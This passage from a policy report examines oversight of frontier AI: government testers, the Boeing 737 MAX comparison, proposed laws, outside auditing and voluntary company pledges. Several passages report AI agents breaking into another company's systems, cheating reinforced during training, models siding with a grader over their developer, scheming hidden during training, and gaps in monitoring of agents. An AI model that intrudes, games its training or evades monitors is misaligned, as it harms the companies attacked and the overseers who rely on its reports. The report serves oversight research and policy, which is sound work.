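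More knowledge inside the agency would not have been enough by itself, because its staff didn't always prevail when they objected. The committee described FAA specialists who wanted better protection for the rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but whose managers sided with Boeing. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

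These inquiries did not show that delegation always fails. No passenger died in an accident on a major US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and manufacturers' employees were certifying aircraft throughout that period. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Congress kept the system, but a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and barred manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

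The AI testing bodies resemble the FAA mainly in how much they depend on the company for information. A developer can change a model late, as Boeing changed MCAS, and testers who have already finished may never learn that their results describe an earlier version. The people best placed to notice the problem work for the developer and may hold shares in it. The ratio of 45 overseers to 1,500 company employees would not be unusual in AI either.

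In other ways, AI oversight differs from the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, and Boeing's representatives had legal duties towards it. The US centre and the British institute cannot block a release, and the developers' own testers have no comparable duties to them. In this respect, AI oversight is weaker than aviation oversight was before the crashes. But the government bodies also test the models directly, so they can find behaviour that the developer never mentioned, while the FAA relied more on Boeing's analysis of a system that the agency did not know well. The FAA also had decades of accident data and detailed safety rules to judge an aircraft against, and AI testers have little of either.

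The Boeing case is therefore good evidence for giving testers enough expert staff, making companies report late changes and protecting employees who raise problems. It is much weaker evidence on whether a government should have the power to license AI models, because the FAA had the equivalent power over aircraft and still certified the 737 MAX.

### Staff who move between testers and developers

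Like Burns, Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from a developer, having worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving government.

Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job biases officials' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues' *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who left for law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in their government work, perhaps because a reputation for skill got them hired. There were exceptions among lawyers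 who joined firms in Washington. AI testers could build a reputation by finding serious flaws, which would encourage them to be tough. But there are so few frontier developers that testers who want to stay in the field may not want to offend any of them.

US law already limits some conflicts of interest among officials who test AI systems. Officials may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest, so they usually have to sell any shares in a company they will test. Ethics rules generally bar new officials for a year from working on matters involving a recent employer. Officials who leave may not represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but they may work for that company.

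A year's exclusion is hard on a small office. If five developers supply most of the models, a specialist hired from one of them can't do perhaps a fifth of the work, including the work they know best. The rule still looks worthwhile. Ordinary rules could have managed Burns's conflict of interest without removing him, by letting him run the centre while somebody else handled Anthropic's models. A ban on all recruitment from developers would leave the testers more dependent on the companies' explanations, which was the FAA's problem.

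### A statute and a protected head

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would therefore give government testing a firmer legal basis but keep it in a department that also promotes American AI.

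The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least prescriptive. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill as introduced would have the commerce secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that verify developers' safety work. The under secretary would have 180 days to make each of three sets of rules, which is a lot for a new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised the bill for saying little about how to set that office up. Trahan has since revised the bill.

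The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, goes furthest in giving the government power over releases, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A licence gives developers a fixed point at which to present evidence, but it also raises the stakes of every test, because political appointees who can influence the tester can then influence which companies are allowed to sell their products.

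The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, was still a discussion draft in early December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

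A statute would prevent a secretary from abolishing the testing body by announcement, but it would not necessarily have protected Burns from dismissal. A US official who appoints somebody can normally dismiss them too, so the commerce secretary could dismiss an under secretary they had appointed unless the law provided otherwise.

Congress can't easily fix this with a protected term of office. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for serious failings during a five-year term. The Court objected to giving so much executive power to one person whom the president could not freely remove. On that reasoning, a scientist who only tests and reports would have a better claim to protection than an under secretary who writes rules and grants licences. This is an argument for keeping the testers separate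 from the regulator, but the design shared by the three bills makes that separation harder.

A weaker safeguard is to require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress beforehand. The law gives this protection, with 30 days' notice, to inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them. A notice rule therefore makes a dismissal politically harder but does little for the person dismissed.

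### Fees and resident evaluators

Funding is easier to fix. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Trahan's office. Congress would still have had to approve the money each year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the new office charge developers fees to offset some of its costs. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is small compared with what any of them spends on computing.

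The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is binding only to the extent that the government testing centre has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. This probably holds only while the number of developers stays small.

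Charging fees also makes a testing body dependent on the companies it tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies since 1992, and the fees now pay for most of its review of new drugs. In exchange, the agency accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The deadlines apparently led to some hasty decisions, although the fees did not buy approvals. A levy on AI developers would be safer if the law set the amount by a formula and the companies had no say in the timetable. Stein and his co-authors recommend mixing fees with public money, which would also help the tester keep operating if either source fell short one year.

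Resident evaluators deal with the lack of information more directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They can walk into the control room, and they hear about a problem before the company writes it up. In AI, a resident evaluator could see how a developer uses an unreleased model internally and whether it changes the model after the official test. Schiff argued in September for independent monitors inside the companies and said legislation was needed to require them of every company. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would specifically make them government evaluators.

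People who work beside a company's staff every day can come to see things the company's way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine its supervision of banks, much of which examiners carried out from offices inside the banks. Beim reported in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, and AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner, because a developer can release several generations of models in that time. They would also need someone outside the company to read their reports and back them in a dispute. Putting evaluators inside the company is not enough if that person is a political appointee with no protection.

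### The British debate

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn Britain's testing institute into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government repeatedly postponed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and Parliament had not passed one by December 2026.

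The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, argued in 2024 that a tester without legal powers depends on companies for access and can do little about what it finds. Supporters of the present arrangement answer that companies would tell an enforcer less. That objection has some merit, and being inside government also helps a tester handle secret information. The UK's AI Security Institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a body further from government might have had to negotiate for that help.

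Legal independence doesn't have to come with the power to punish, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the UK government's economic forecasts since 2010, cannot fine anyone or change a budget. But a 2011 law gives it a duty to report, freedom over how it does its work and a right to government information. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar law for the AI Security Institute could protect its head and its right to publish while leaving enforcement to another body. Unlike the budget office, though, the institute would need a right of access to models held by private companies, and developers would be most likely to resist that provision.

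## Review by outside auditors

Government testers mostly examine models. They seldom see how a developer guards a model's files, who can overrule its safety staff, or how employees use versions never released to the public. An external auditor, an organisation outside both the developer and the government, can check these things if the developer lets it read internal documents and question staff. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing of frontier developers in this full sense did not yet exist. More than ten of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have a stake in the idea, but other industries have relied on something similar for decades. By December 2026 several reviewers had tried parts of this kind of auditing, and Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028.

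### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could give expert help with biological weapons unless its filters block nearly all such requests. An auditor checking that promise first has to agree on a scope with the developer. The easiest scope is the public chatbot, but the developer probably also has research versions that only its staff use, and versions with weaker filters for particular customers. Brundage and his co-authors call it an abstraction error when an audit is right about the part it examined and readers take it as a verdict on the whole company. They want auditors to look at computing hardware and management as well as models, and to be free to widen the scope if they find something worrying.

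The developer usually chooses the auditor and negotiates a confidential contract with them. Few organisations have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor may hire biologists or professional hackers and take responsibility for their work. The lead auditor should not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold.

The auditor needs access to the developer's documents, staff and systems. The documents include risk assessments, incident reports, minutes of release meetings and records of how the developer used its computing power. In interviews, the auditor can ask who approved the last release and whether anybody objected. Access to the systems can range from sending the model questions, as a customer would, to inspecting the numbers inside it. To protect trade secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor work in its offices, on a monitored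 laptop, and take no copies away.

To test the claim about biological weapons, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, attacks the filters with new methods, and checks that the version being tested is the one the developer sells. The auditor also compares the written policy with what the developer did. If the policy requires a safety manager to sign a form before each launch, the auditor can check whether the date on the form is earlier than the launch date.

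The auditor then sends a draft to the developer, which can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. If the auditor tested last month's filter by mistake, the developer should point that out. If the developer wants "serious" changed to "moderate", it is disputing the conclusion, and the auditor should record the objection and decide alone. The final report gives the scope, anything left out and why, the conclusions with reasons, and recommendations. The board and senior executives get the full report, and the public gets a summary, ideally with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

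The auditor later returns to check whether the developer has fixed the problems. The original conclusions may no longer hold by then, because a developer can change a filter or give a model a new tool at any time. The paper therefore recommends that each report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that its certification lapse when those conditions change.

### Four levels of assurance

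An "audit" could mean three weeks of questioning a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. They also give cost estimates, which are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
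| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; unredacted safety documents; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant messages; continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware |
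| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The levels grade the audit, not the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The first two levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor can report that it found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, it can report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that is lying, and AAL-4 is supposed to be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival countries.

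Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper came out. The paper recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It predicted that AAL-2 would become practical in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. That timetable now looks optimistic, because the best-known outside reviews of 2026 lasted days or weeks, or covered a single model.

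AEF-1, a more modest standard, sets conditions for outside evaluations of a model. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight research and testing organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage et al., AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose who did the work, its scope, the limits on their access and any restrictions on publishing. Evaluators must also choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on the result. The standard does not set a required level of safety for models. An evaluator that meets all of its conditions may still have an interest in being rehired by the same developer.

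### What honesty costs an auditor

An auditor might earn $1 million a year from a developer and expect four more years of work. If it finds a serious problem and thinks an adverse report would carry a 50% risk of losing the client, reporting honestly has an expected cost of $2 million (0.5 × 4 × $1 million). If a lax audit has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $20 million for its expected cost to be greater than that of an honest report.

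This calculation treats the whole fee as profit. If the auditor keeps only a fifth of the fee after paying its staff, being honest costs it $400,000, and a penalty above $4 million is enough. A reputation for toughness might also attract other clients, though there are few others at the frontier.

Larger penalties stop adding deterrence once they exceed what an auditor can pay. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote frontier auditing, and The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million. A $100 million fine would deter an organisation of that size no more than a $20 million fine, because either would bankrupt it. Heavy liability might also lead small auditors to refuse the riskiest models, which need auditing most.

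Reducing the auditor's risk of losing work and catching more lax audits are more promising than raising the penalty. If the developer no longer chose its auditor, the risk of losing the work by being honest might fall from 50% to 5%. Honesty would then cost the auditor $200,000 on average, and the penalty for a lax audit would only have to exceed $2 million. If inspectors also caught half of all lax audits, a penalty above $400,000 would be enough.

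### The Gujarat trial

Economists tested changes of this kind on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 each plant with high pollution potential had hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. By 2009 the auditors, the plants and the board agreed the reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

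Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges measured pollution again after a random 20% of the auditors' visits. The auditors knew this could happen but not when, and in the second year they earned a bonus for accuracy. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the new fee as 45,000 rupees an audit. Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees, although a full audit cost about 40,000, so many auditors had probably skipped some measurements.

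The researchers also checked readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for soot and dust, but the true figure was 59%. They had also reported that nearly three quarters of plants were just below the limit, when only 19% were.

Under the new rules, false reports that a plant met the limit fell by 80%, from 29% of reports to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the drop.

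The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. The trial is unusually good evidence because it tracked the effect of an audit through to a reduction in harm. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditor.

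The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, higher pay or repeat measurements had the largest effect. In a second experiment, the researchers roughly doubled the number of official inspections, from two to four a year. The board cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The audits were also backed by a regulator with real power. In the year before the trial, almost 10% of plants had temporarily lost their water or electricity as a punishment.

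An AI audit is harder to check than an audit of a chimney's emissions. A second engineer can measure the same smoke with the same instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. Some parts of an AI audit are easier to check, such as how many dangerous requests a filter blocks or whether a manager signed a form before the launch. A second team could repeat a sample of this work, as the engineering colleges did for the pollution audits. The most useful lesson for AI is that the same pollution auditors gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them and whether anybody checked their work.

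### Public inspection of financial auditors

Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors select past audits and review the working papers.

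Some foreign governments kept out inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so researchers could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised trial, and countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but both sets of results are consistent with inspections improving audits.

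Those who inspect auditors also need oversight. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine so that KPMG staff could revise the files beforehand. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million.

Public inspection would increase the chance that an AI auditor is caught doing lax work, which was 10% in the earlier example. Inspection would be less reliable than in finance at first, because the PCAOB's inspectors check audits against detailed rules that do not yet exist for AI. AI auditors will also find it harder than accountants to spread their income across many clients. Accountants commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only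 clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

### What reviewers saw in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that two of its Claude models would sabotage people's work. METR saw the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. For another analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document so that it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable, which readers of the redacted version cannot judge.

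OpenAI had outside reviewers read drafts of its risk assessment and recommend changes before it released gpt-oss, an open model, in August 2025. It then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and rejected. This is some of the clearest evidence that outsiders changed a developer's safety work, though the reviewers advised on methods and did not audit the company. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. Competitors have the expertise and motive to find faults, but each also knows that the other will report on it in turn.

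In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way to test a closed model without the developer seeing the questions or handing over the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes their use of a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read. Each side approved the software in advance. The model and the questions then entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

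The trial showed that the method can work, but it revealed almost nothing about safety at Google. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small enough to fit on a single chip, and AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence without publishing a score. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all the code and relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was secure. According to the designers, the method needed less than 5% extra computing. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and manual code review, which should get cheaper if companies reuse the same arrangements.

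Reviewers got much closer access to a developer after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. METR published their report, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. In its own account, published the same day, OpenAI described rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and acknowledged that training had reinforced the behaviour. The outside reviewers couldn't check this account of training, although it matters most for preventing a repeat.

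Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to routinely assess training runs. It argues that a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, in which case an auditor who sees only the finished model will find nothing. It proposes three tiers of access: to intermediate versions of the model, to the training data, and to records of how staff responded to warning signs. Apollo tested versions from different stages of an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against its developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from the demand, but this result supports its case for looking at more than the final version.

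METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI has since widened the system's coverage.

Reviews can also lead a developer to change its terms for reviewers. After incidents in outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI promised to reconsider how it agrees the scope of such tests with testers, when it lets them use the internet, and when it lowers a model's safeguards. Stricter isolation would protect the public from a test that goes wrong, but depending on the new terms, it could also give testers less freedom to find serious problems.

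### Laws that require an audit

Illinois became the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers that build the most computing-intensive models and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

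The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail about the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking. The report must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

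These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. Even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's result, an auditor who hopes to be hired next year has a reason to be lenient. State officials may also be unable to check the audit, because they have no explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026).

The auditor also measures the developer largely against a safety framework that the developer wrote. A company could set a very high threshold for a dangerous ability, follow its framework and get a clean report. A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to be covered by the law, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Customers and journalists who read the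 summary may have more effect on developers than the penalties do.

New York's legislature passed a similar rule in the RAISE Act, but the rule was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, and the law on frontier models that the state passed in 2025 doesn't require them. Illinois has tried to keep Congress from indirectly removing the Illinois audit rule. Its engrossed bill would let developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law also required independent audits.

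Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models, and must give them adequate access, information and time. Developers are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Because the code is mainly about evaluating models, a developer can meet this requirement without letting anyone audit how it makes decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring audits of large online platforms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider trend that includes those audits.

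Where these laws don't apply, audits depend on voluntary commitments and buyers' requirements. The September 2026 accord sets a deadline for its signatories to hire auditors, and governments could make audits a condition of purchase.

### Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which hires the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, convene its founding members to start one. Auditors would then not have to please any single client. But if the developers also ran the fund, they might still avoid hiring auditors who caused trouble for the industry. Brundage has suggested that "auditees can pay but not select", which would mean that somebody outside the companies chooses the auditors.

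Some reviewers charge no fees. Donors fund METR, which also accepts free model access and computing credits from AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts computing credits, and The Decoder reported that AVERI had accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Reviewers funded by donations don't have to fear losing a fee, but they may still fear losing access. Only a legal duty to admit auditors, like the one in Illinois, addresses that fear, and it works better if the developer can't choose a friendlier auditor instead.

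Random assignment prevents developers from choosing their auditors, and the Gujarat trial supports it. Its main difficulty in AI is the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, in organisations with different specialities. If only two teams can assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little randomness, though it would still stop a developer from dropping a critical auditor. Developers would also object to admitting an auditor they hadn't vetted, with some reason, since a careless auditor could leak a model or a dangerous method.

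Accreditation would help with that objection. A public or professional body could check auditors' skills and security before they entered the lottery, and academic researchers could train for a licence, which would enlarge the pool. But accreditation alone does little about payment. Arthur Andersen, for example, was licensed and highly respected. Licensing matters more if somebody inspects auditors' work and can revoke their licences.

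For this reason Brundage and his co-authors propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would approve its standards, and it could inspect audits, revoke licences and fine auditors or refer them for prosecution. It could also check an audit by giving a second team the same access and comparing the findings. To make the overseer harder to capture, they want a substantial share of its board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments to share the power to appoint and dismiss members. It would need money and, in most countries, new legislation, so it is unlikely to be ready for the first Illinois audits.

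Illinois could start more cheaply by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning one to each developer and setting the fee. The Gujarat pollution board runs a similar scheme for many more companies. Illinois could then pay a second team to repeat part of one or two audits each year. It would have to amend its law to do this and to give officials the right to read the unredacted reports, which they would need to compare the two teams' findings.

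## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

No federal law requires American AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and Illinois's requirement doesn't start until 2028. Until then, much of what developers do for safety depends on voluntary commitments, which are public pledges to a government with no legal penalty for breaking them. The White House collected pledges from AI companies in 2023 and 2026, and the British and South Korean governments collected others at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies have kept some of these pledges, but outsiders can't tell whether they have kept many of the others, because the pledges are too vague or the results are private.

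### Why a company might keep a promise it could break

Reputation gives a developer one reason to keep its voluntary commitments, as long as somebody would notice if it broke them. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the company that has kept its word, and engineers who care about safety may leave a company that hasn't.

Peer pressure can make a promise easier to keep. A developer that delays a launch by four weeks to finish promised tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. If all its rivals have promised the same tests, and each can see that the others are doing them, the developer risks losing far fewer customers. The pressure is weaker when a strong competitor hasn't made the same promise.

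Companies may also keep pledges to persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) found that American companies cut toxic emissions more in states with many members of environmental groups, where tougher rules were presumably more likely. Without that threat, pledges can have very little effect. The US chemical industry's association adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, at first without penalties or outside checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that the association's members reduced their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies did.

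Consumer protection law can indirectly penalize companies that break voluntary pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that falsely says it has kept a pledge may be breaking the law. The commission's chairman also helps lead the task force that follows up the 2026 pledge, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). But a precise promise is easier to prove false than a vague one, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

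### Three sets of promises

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 in July 2023, 8 more that September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 at first, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | 6 |
| Promises | Test models inside and outside the company; share information on risks; secure model weights; reward people who report flaws; label AI-made content; report abilities and limits; research social risks; apply AI to major social problems | Publish a framework that sets limits on severe risks; don't develop or deploy a model that can't stay within them; tell the public how this is going | Monitor models; have an internal team check the controls; hire an outside auditor; have a board committee oversee the work |
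| Deadlines | None; companies were to start at once | Frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None at first; officials and companies agreed dates in December 2026 |
| Monitoring | None | Companies report on themselves | A committee inside each company; a government working group |
| Stated consequences | None | None | None |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them the most essential part of an AI system.

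The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could sign without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

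### The 2023 pledges, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. For model weights, they asked whether a company had described its security practices, had a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limited access to staff who needed it.

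A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the pledges.

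The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on securing model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract, but 23% according to its results section and score tables. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data software to governments. The introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the tables give it full marks. The overall average is about 53% either way.

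Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92%, but those that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US centre.

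Companies in this study often scored zero because they had published nothing on the subject. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights very well and still score zero for saying nothing about it. It might have a good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Salesforce lost a point because it did not specify that its programme paying outsiders to report software flaws covered its AI systems. If the programme did cover them, one more sentence on the company's website would have earned the point without any change in practice.

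The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though, according to the study, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A document describing a security programme also doesn't prove that the programme works. The study is best read as a measure of what companies could show the public, and on that measure even the highest-scoring companies fell short of promises they had made at the White House.

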